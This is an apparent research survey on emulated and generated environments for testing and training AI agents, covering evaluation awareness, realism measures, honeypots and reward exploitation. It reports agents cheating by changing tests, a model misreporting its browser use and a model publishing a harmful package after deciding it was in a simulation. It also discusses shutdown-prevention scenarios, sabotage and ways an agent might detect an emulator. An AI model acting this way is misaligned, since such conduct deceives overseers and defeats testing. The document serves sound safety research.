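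False alarms are much easier to catch than false reassurance. If a test flags 30 sessions out of 1,000, someone can read all 30 and look up what the real tools would have done. The cases of false reassurance are among the other 970, and their transcripts look fine. A judge can catch some of them by asking, for example, whether the agent checked what an account was for before deleting it. To find the rest, someone has to compare the test with what happens on real systems.

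In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used real ChatGPT conversations to predict how often an unreleased model would misbehave. They had the model write the next reply and counted various kinds of misbehaviour, then counted the same kinds in actual use after the release. Across 60 such forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

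Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecasts covered chat conversations rather than sessions in an emulated shell, where there are more details to get wrong.

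### What gives an emulator away

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Anthropic separates cues that come from the task, such as unusual authority for the agent or conveniently exposed sensitive data, from cues that come from the environment, such as implausible user behavior, contradictory tool outputs or obvious bait. A better emulator removes the environmental cues but leaves those in the task.

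The simplest way to measure awareness is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which some models did this in 17 to 21% of audits. This is a lower bound, because a model can notice that it is being tested without writing it down.

Another measure is the realism win rate, which is how often a model judges an audit transcript to be more realistic than a transcript from real use. If the model can't tell them apart, the rate is 50%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used Petri to set up debugging tasks with a test that no correct code could pass, to see whether the agent would cheat by changing the test. These audits had a win rate of only 4.6%.

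This measure probably overstates how much an agent notices during a session. The ranking model sees the whole transcript, can compare it with a real one and knows that exactly one of the two is a test, while an agent halfway through a task has none of these advantages. The real transcripts may also involve duller tasks, so the model can pick the more dramatic transcript as the test without noticing anything wrong with the emulated tools.

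Kissane and colleagues also looked at the reasons the ranking model gave. A frequent one was that the test transcript was "too clean", and others were unrealistic users, artificial pressure and inconsistent tool results. The transcripts look clean because an auditor inventing a software project tends to write only the files the task needs, whereas real projects are full of old and irrelevant code.

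Models also mistake real interactions for tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes rated real coding sessions as tests with high confidence, and it tended to find real conversations with harmful requests less realistic than ordinary ones. In about 1% of their responses to real harmful requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that they might be in a test. An agent's suspicion therefore doesn't prove that the emulator made a mistake.

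### Intruders in an emulated shell

Honeypots, used in computer security, offer separate evidence about whether anyone can recognize an emulated shell. A honeypot is a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract intruders and watch what they do. The widely used honeypot Cowrie imitates a Linux shell with fixed replies and a ready-made file system. This is safe, but an intruder who types something unusual may recognize the imitation. Newer honeypots use a language model to write the replies. *LLMHoney* (2025) combines a language model with a stored system state so that it can handle uncommon commands without contradicting earlier output.

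An intruder has a strong reason to find out whether the computer is real, so honeypots are a harder test of an emulator than most agent benchmarks. *ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested honeypots with 1,032 sequences of three commands. The first command in each sequence queries the network, the second queries related software and the third queries the hardware. For example, an intruder might look up the addresses of the wireless interface `wlan0`, then its configuration and then the device behind it. The researchers ran every command on a physical Linux machine to get the true output.

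GPT-5.4-mini compared each honeypot's output with the real machine's. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 91% of the time on whether a reply was authentic and 97% of the time on whether a sequence was consistent. The language models' replies were more authentic than Cowrie's, but became less authentic with each command. The models also had trouble staying consistent across the three commands, while Cowrie was more consistent because its replies are rigid. Port numbers were easier to keep consistent than relationships, such as which address belongs to which interface.

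The problems show up within three commands, while an agent's session can easily run to forty. But the judge had the real output for comparison, which an intruder would not have. The commands were also fixed in advance, so nobody followed up on a suspicious reply as a real intruder would.

A skilled intruder can also detect an emulated system without judging its text. *SoK* (2025), a survey of language-model honeypots, lists things that a language model can't fake, including network signatures, realistic timing and the traffic a program would send. Some malicious programs check whether a computer they have broken into can attack other computers. An emulated shell can print that the attack has started, but no traffic reaches the target.

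An agent in a safety test usually can't check its tools' output against an independent source because everything it learns about the outside world comes through the emulator. If it sends a message to a second computer and then checks on that computer whether it arrived, the emulator writes both replies. The agent can only look for contradictions or request results that are hard to produce but easy to check. For instance, it could use the shell to factor a large number, then multiply the factors to check the answer. A wrong answer would be strong evidence of an emulator, though there seem to be no published cases of an agent trying this.

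There is less evidence about people. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which experts judged a language model's replies one command at a time, a method that wouldn't reveal contradictions that appear later.

### Attempts at more realistic tests

Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. The team also rewrote many of the instructions, for example by adding specific names and places and making opportunities to misbehave appear later and less conveniently. The median relative reduction in how often Claude models mentioned being in a test was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the new instructions alone, and 47.3% with both.

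As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The team read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the better-hidden opportunities, which could easily be mistaken for good behaviour. A test therefore has to record whether the agent noticed the opportunity as well as whether it took it.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), tool definitions and code from software projects. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The ranking model flagged audits as too clean much less often, but it flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often. A real project gives the auditor more to keep track of, which can lead to more mistakes later.

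Real material helped much less in a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate was near zero with the original instruction, 15.0% with a rewritten instruction, and 19.3% with both the rewritten instruction and real material. The situation itself looked like a test, and more realistic code would not have changed that.

Ahlqvist and colleagues instead used more computing power for each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action. For two rounds, a copy of the model under test criticizes each version and the auditor revises it. The copy then compares the results in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use. The table shows realism win rates before and after this change.

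| Model under test | Standard Petri | With drafting and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Every model improved, but none came close to 50%. More capable models seem harder to fool. In a related experiment, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the test transcript 66% of the time even with standard Petri. Part of the gain may be specific to the measure, because the same model criticized the drafts and ranked the finished transcripts. But part of it was real, since other models judged that the agents less often mentioned being tested.

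The method sometimes distracted from the audit's purpose. This problem was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticism stayed focused on the audit's goal only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the agent inside real coding software such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tool definitions are genuine. However, the auditor still intercepts most tool calls and makes up the results. In coding tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, this setup raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

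One experiment took the opening messages from 50 real coding sessions and had the auditor emulate the user and tools from there. Because the tasks came from real sessions, an unusual task couldn't give the test away. Neither method on its own brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Both models could still recognize the test most of the time, so the emulated user and tools must have contained enough clues.

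Other researchers start from real sessions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor continue a public coding session, and describes a similar method, LURE, that replays a real session and adds one request at the end. Williams and colleagues' simulated deployments also begin with real conversations, and the models in them showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in normal use. The weakness of this approach is that the emulator must take over from a real computer without access to most of that computer's state.

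### A bad act in a suspected simulation

Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning that the company it works for is probably fictional, and then deletes evidence of fraud. On one reading, the test has exposed a real disposition, because the agent knew what it was doing and the same weights will choose its actions on a real system. On another, the agent was role-playing. If it believed the company was fictional, it may have continued the plot as it would in a story, with no more ill will than someone who robs a bank in a video game.

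The readings imply different results as tests become more realistic. If bad behaviour is mostly role-play, it should become rarer. If agents have bad dispositions that they hide when they suspect a test, bad behaviour should become more common. If suspicion doesn't affect agents much, the rate should stay about the same.

Making tests more realistic has had mixed effects so far. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that concerning behaviour rose in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash when the audits became more realistic, but fell in GPT-5.5. They also report that in Gram, a similar tool for testing Gemini agents, measured sabotage fell close to zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible debugging tasks.

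This evidence is inconclusive because making a test more realistic usually changes the situation as well as the agent's beliefs about it. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, when it had found clear wrongdoing, had been bluntly told to drop it and had nobody to turn to. The realistic audits never combined those conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. It may have been role-playing in the standard audits, or it may just have responded to the different circumstances, as a reasonable employee would when a manager is available.

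Sonnet 4.6 has the reverse problem. In the standard audits, the harm tended to be explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic audits, the harm was part of routine work, and it often went along after identifying the problem in its reasoning. This is worrying and hard to explain as role-play, but the realistic requests were also subtler, which made them easier to go along with.

Kissane and colleagues' experiment is the cleanest of these because it kept the task the same and changed mainly the surroundings. But it had only 50 audits for each version. If the agent cheated in about half of them, only a change of about 20 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance. Even the improved audits lost two thirds of their comparisons with real sessions, so the agent may have been suspicious in both versions.

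Even if the role-play reading is right and the agent does harm only when it believes nothing is real, it may not be safe, because models don't reliably recognize when a situation is real. Claude Mythos 5 published its harmful software package on the real internet after convincing itself that it was in a simulation. Kissane and colleagues found that two Claude models suspected a test in 1% of real conversations with harmful requests. At that rate, an agent would be wrong about 1,000 times in 100,000 such conversations, and it could do real harm in any of those cases.

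## Designs that leave less to the emulator

An ordinary emulator determines at run time whether a call succeeds, what the call changes and what the agent reads afterwards. Developers can move some of this work out of the emulator. SWE-World, for example, handles files in a real sandbox. Other designs store the state outside the emulator, or use a language model to write the whole environment as code before training starts.

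### Supplying the state and the code

Liu and colleagues built a test that gives the emulator the full state and the tool's code with every call. The same setup also works as a design for emulators. The emulator lists the changes to the state, and ordinary software stores the state and applies those changes.

Storing the state separately from the transcript prevents the emulator from losing track of earlier changes. If an agent deleted a folder a hundred turns ago, the stored state no longer contains it. The prompt also needs no session history, so at zero temperature two agents that make the same call in the same state should get the same reply, even if one of them had listed a folder twice. Without that history, the prompt also leaves out anything the agent claimed earlier, unless the agent saved the claim in a file. A developer can inspect the stored state after any call, which is impossible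 when the state exists only as a transcript.

The emulator still has to predict what each call changes, and it often gets this wrong. The small emulator that Liu and colleagues trained narrowly beat the large models, and its advantage was on small updates. On calls that change seven or more things, it got 12% right, compared with 28% for GLM-5.

Another version of the emulator, trained only on calls that change something, got more states right overall (47.5% instead of 45.3%), so a developer choosing between the two by state accuracy would have picked it. But it never wrote the correct reply to a call that failed or changed nothing. It tended to report success instead, which would teach an agent training with it that calls don't fail.

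Some of the remaining errors look easy to fix. For example, the emulator could write a placeholder wherever the real code stores the current time, and software could then fill in the time.

A bigger objection is that anyone who has a tool's working code and its full state can run the code, as Liu and colleagues did to get the right answers. Emulation makes sense here only if the code can't run, or if only a description of what the tool should do is available. Their test doesn't cover tools with unwritten rules. For some of its tools, *CompoWorld* (2026) uses a similar emulator that generates both the reply and the updates to the stored state. It judges its environments mostly by how much agents improve after training in them, and concedes that this can't prove that every environment is accurate.

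Liu and colleagues replaced the large models in EnvScaler, a system that generates environments as code, with the small emulator and report that this cut costs by over 90%. Slightly more environments passed the system's quality filter (204 instead of 191), but the researchers acknowledge that the filter resembles the emulator's training data, which makes this result partly circular.

### Varying the emulator

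Using several emulators leaves just as many decisions to language models, but an agent gains less by exploiting the quirks of any one of them. Suppose honest work succeeds 50% of the time with each of four emulators, while a certain phrase succeeds 90% of the time with one and 10% with the others. An agent that trains only with the first will learn the phrase. If each attempt uses one of the four at random, the phrase succeeds only 30% of the time, so honest work is better. Exploiting a mistake that all four emulators share works as well as before, and language models do share some mistakes, such as accepting a call because it sounds reasonable.

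Robotics researchers call this approach domain randomization. They vary simulator settings such as friction and lighting during training, hoping the range will include real conditions. For emulated environments, the evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. The LOGIGEN agent that trained with a more random user held up better when paired with a different user. Tang and colleagues randomized some task settings, such as the number of tools and the user's expertise, in about half of their tasks. Their agent scored 46.4% on multi-turn tasks with this variation and 44.5% without it, a small difference based on one run of each.

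Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate disturbance more directly in *AgentRobustBench*. They disturbed 199 tasks, each needing a single tool call, in 22 ways. Typos and rewording lowered the accuracy of the 21 models tested by less than 5 percentage points. Runtime errors, such as a timeout on the first call, lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40.

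They then used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 disturbed examples, and compared it with a public model trained by the same method on clean examples. The new model's accuracy on disturbed tasks was 46.3%, compared with 40.4% for the public model, and it did no worse on clean tasks. The training examples were fixed text and included no runtime errors, but success after a runtime error still rose from about 32% to 41%. This was mainly because the model failed to make a second call less often, in 240 of nearly 1,200 cases, down from 380.

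So training with some kinds of disturbance can help an agent handle kinds it has never met, which is the hope for varied emulators. But no emulator was involved, and the tasks were much shorter than a typical agent session. The scoring also gives full credit for repeating the correct call after any error, including a refusal of access. On a real system, an agent that keeps trying after a refusal isn't obviously an improvement.

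### Environments written once as code

A language model can instead write the environment before training and not generate the tools' replies afterwards. *EnvScaler* (2026) does this because emulators produce false information, give inconsistent replies and have no lasting state to inspect. It first generates the skeleton of an environment, then adds tasks, starting data and programs that check the final state. This produced 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios, according to *EnvSched* (2026).

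In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to build 1,000 environments. For an online shop, for example, GPT-5 lists ten tasks a customer might want done, designs a database to support them and fills it with sample records. It then writes the tools in Python, so no tool call needs a language model once the environment is built. For each task, it also writes a program that compares the database before and after the agent's work. Software runs each piece and returns any error messages to GPT-5, which gets up to five tries. The average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code, and generating 100 environments costs about $57.

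This restores fixed rules. The same call in the same state does the same thing, apart from details such as the time, and anyone can read the code that does it. Two million lines are too many to read in full, but a developer who suspects that an agent is abusing a refund tool can go straight to the refund function. Li and colleagues describe a stricter version, AutoWebWorld, in their survey of agent environments. It builds each website as a finite state machine, a complete list of states and the permitted moves between them, so software can enumerate the routes through the site.

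*Agent World Model* also has one of the few direct comparisons between coded and emulated environments. One set of agents trained in the coded environments, and another trained on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 writing the tools' replies. In the coded environments, the team also tried two judges, one that read only the transcript and one that also received the database changes. The table shows overall scores on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark.

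| Agent | Before training | GPT-5 as emulator | Code, judge reads transcript only | Code, judge also gets database changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 54.9 | 55.5 | 51.9 | 64.5 |
| 8 billion | 53.8 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| 14 billion | 61.3 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The full coded system did best at every model size. Wang and colleagues credit the consistency of coded environments, but much of the advantage may come from the reward, and less from more accurate replies, because an emulated session has no database for the judge to inspect. When the judge had only the transcript, agents trained in code did no better overall than agents trained in the emulator. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where a consistent state should matter most, the 14-billion-parameter agent scored 52.4 after emulated training and 51.9 after training in code, which also fits this explanation.

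Part of the gain may also come from the test format. Agents had to reach every tool through two general functions, one that lists tools and one that calls them. With this interface, the 8-billion-parameter model got about 60% of the simplest calls right before training and 80% after. Tang and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model of the same size on a newer version of BFCL with the usual interface, and it got 88% without extra training.

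In their own comparison, Qwen3-8B did better on five of six tests after training in their emulator than after training in EnvScaler's or Agent World Model's environments. Training with Agent World Model left the model's multi-turn score almost unchanged, at 39.8%. Emulation was also quicker, taking 30 hours against 170 for EnvScaler on the same hardware. Each team found that its own method worked best, so it's still unclear whether coded environments train better agents, though they are much easier to inspect.

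### Bugs the agent can find

Generated code has ordinary bugs. *Agent World Model* had two language models examine 100 of its environments and 100 of EnvScaler's:

| | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with a bug | 74–83% | 83–88% |
| Bugs per environment | 2.7–4.1 | 1.8–2.2 |
| Tasks that a bug makes impossible | 12–14% | 47–57% |

The ranges give the two models' verdicts. One team audited both its own environments and its rival's, so the comparison needs some caution. The team also inspected bugs in its own environments by hand. It attributed 44% to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as empty or out-of-range values, and 14% to operations that broke the database's rules.

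Most of these bugs probably just waste attempts. About 4% of training attempts ended in an environment error, usually because the agent did something that crashed a tool. A crash earns no reward, so training doesn't reinforce the actions that cause it.

A missing check is more dangerous. Suppose an agent has to bring a bank account up to $500, and the transfer tool doesn't reject negative amounts. The agent can "transfer" −$100 out of the account, which raises the balance by $100 to $500. A program that checks only the balance then gives the agent full marks. Reinforcement learning is good at finding tricks like this because the agent makes many attempts and the trick works every time.

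The audit doesn't separate bugs that block a task from bugs that count a failed task as a success, and *Agent World Model* reports no agent exploiting either kind. If an agent did exploit a bug, the developer could reproduce the exploit, fix the faulty line of code and rerun the affected attempts.

Code-based rewards are also vulnerable to bugs. In *Agent World Model*, agents scored 5 to 9 points lower on BFCL when a program alone decided success than when a program and a judge did so together. *Agent World Model* explains that a rigid check can fail a good attempt when the environment malfunctions, whereas a judge that also reads the transcript can identify what went wrong.

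### More environments or more tasks?

When environments are easy to generate, a developer has to decide which ones to generate. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models at Apple to study this choice in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. Their system produced 64 apps with 10,472 tool functions, and 458,752 tasks. Each task comes with a program that solves it and a program that checks the result. The system keeps a task only if the check fails on the untouched database and passes after the solver has run. This removes impossible tasks and tasks that are already complete, but it can't catch a check that is too lenient, such as one that confirms an order exists without verifying the delivery address.

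With 64 to 512 tasks in total, agents did best when all the tasks came from eight apps. From about 4,000 tasks upward, they did best with all 64 apps. Szot and colleagues summarize the pattern in a formula:

score = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

A is the number of apps, S the number of starting databases for each task, D the amount of irrelevant data in each database, and T the number of tasks per app. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first factor is a ceiling that depends on variety. The second is how close the agent gets to that ceiling as it practises more tasks in each app, so adding tasks to the same few apps eventually stops helping. On larger training runs not used for fitting, the formula was off by an average of 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the total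 number of tasks.

The mix of tasks matters most for small models. With the number of tasks fixed at 32,768, a more varied set raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's score from 38.4% to 45.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across everyday apps. A 27-billion-parameter agent's score rose only from 73.8% to 74.1%.

A variety of apps should also limit exploitation, as several emulators would, because a bug in one of 64 apps affects only a small share of the reward. This study can't show whether it does, because its agents learned by imitating successful sessions of a stronger model, GLM-5.2, and had no opportunity to search for bugs.

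On AppWorld's harder tasks, Szot and colleagues' largest training set raised the 4-billion-parameter agent from 14.7% to 66.4%. SimSAT, a method in which a language model makes up every tool reply, had already reached 58.8%. As Szot and colleagues point out, the training sets differed in size and in other ways, so the gap is weak evidence that tools written in code train agents better than emulated ones.

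### Generated tasks on real computers

Even the replies can be real. In *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes command-line tasks, but a real Linux container executes every command. For each task, the model also writes a recipe for the container and tests for the result. Software builds the container and discards the task if the tests already pass. OpenAI's o3 then attempts each remaining task 16 times, and any task it never solves is discarded. This last step removes about half of the remaining candidates and leaves 3,255 tasks.

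This design removes every error in the emulated replies, but the tasks and tests can still be bad. It also carries the cost of running containers and requires a secure sandbox. The filter discards good tasks that are too hard for o3.

Agents improved a lot on new tasks from the same generator, but much less on TerminalBench 2.0, whose 89 tasks come from people:

| Agent | Generated tasks | TerminalBench 2.0 |
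|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitation training | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B gained 43 points on generated tasks but solved only about one more task on TerminalBench. The container's replies were perfect, so they can't explain the gap. TerminalBench is much harder, and Gandhi and colleagues say their generated tasks look more like programming-contest problems than the vague requests people actually make. Training on unrepresentative tasks can produce a narrow agent even when the replies are accurate.

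### A whole synthetic computer

*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes WildAWM, a system from Microsoft Research and several universities that generates entire personal computers. It creates a fictional person with a job, contacts and ongoing projects, then builds up that person's computer one day at a time. For each day, a coding agent writes a program that updates the databases, websites and files. The system keeps the result only if two separate runs of the program produce the same state. By the last day, the average computer holds about 172,000 database records and 50 local files.

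The system produced 341 tasks, each requiring a graphical interface, MCP tools and the command line. In one, a technician's agent has to compare stock lists, choose a surge protector and put it in an online shopping basket. Two products have identical specifications, so the agent must look at the photographs to tell them apart. A text-only emulator could hardly pose this problem. GPT-6 Astra solves about 60% of the tasks.

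Training on these computers raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight outside benchmarks from 42.8 to 53.4. Some of that gain came from imitating 100 sessions by GLM-5.2 before reinforcement learning. Without that step, the average was 48.1.

But fixed rules don't make a copy accurate. *CUA-Universe* (2026) argues that agents trained on generated websites still face a gap when they move to actual software. A generated shopping site may have consistent rules that no real shop follows, and rerunning its code won't reveal this.

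### Checks during training

A developer can guard against late failures by pausing training at intervals to score the agent in an executable environment that it doesn't train in. There is reasonable evidence for this check, since training results alone would not have shown the LOGIGEN agent's decline. Tang and colleagues tracked BFCL scores throughout training and saw them keep improving. They needed an outside measure because their system makes tasks harder whenever the agent does well, so the reward is a poor guide to progress.

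The test needs enough tasks to distinguish a small decline from chance variation. If an agent succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 tasks and 2.5 points on 400. If the emulated tools have no real counterpart, the developer has to use a related benchmark, which can reveal general damage but not a trick that works only on an invented tool.

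Switching to an emulator that the agent has not encountered takes less work, since it may only require changing the model name in a settings file. LOGIGEN supports this for simulated users. There seems to be no published test of it for emulated tools, and the closest is *AgentRobustBench*'s use of unseen runtime errors. A sharp drop in the agent's score with the new emulator would be a good reason to investigate, though the new emulator might just be worse. A steady score is weaker evidence because both emulators may reproduce the same false claims.

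*MintAct* (2026) trains agents in 3,348 generated phone and desktop environments that run as deterministic code. But a judge decides whether the agent succeeded, and the same judge scores it on held-out tasks. If the agent had learned to fool that judge, its held-out score would probably rise too.

Reading the attempts with the highest rewards is sensible because training reinforces them. It would have made SWE-World's collapse easy to spot, since the patches that earned high rewards were short and invalid. No study seems to have measured how many exploits such reading catches, and it will miss any that look like normal work. Reading attempts that were marked wrong can also reveal mistakes in the checker. Tang and colleagues read 20 that a rule-based scorer had rejected and found that half were correct.

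WildAWM automates a more thorough version of this before training begins. Different agents make six attempts at each task, half of them with a hint. A checking program, a judge that reads the transcript and a second judge that inspects the computer must agree on all six. The system also gives the second judge the opposite of the actual verdict, and rejects the task if the judge then changes its answer.

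These checks were tested by removing them one at a time. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 31.9 across four benchmarks after it was trained to imitate sessions on tasks that had passed every check. When the judges did not have to agree, it averaged 22.6, barely above its 22.3 before training. Without the misleading question, it averaged 27.9, although its score on one benchmark of desktop tasks rose from 17.2 to 24.1. Individual results are clearly noisy, but requiring agreement had a large effect.
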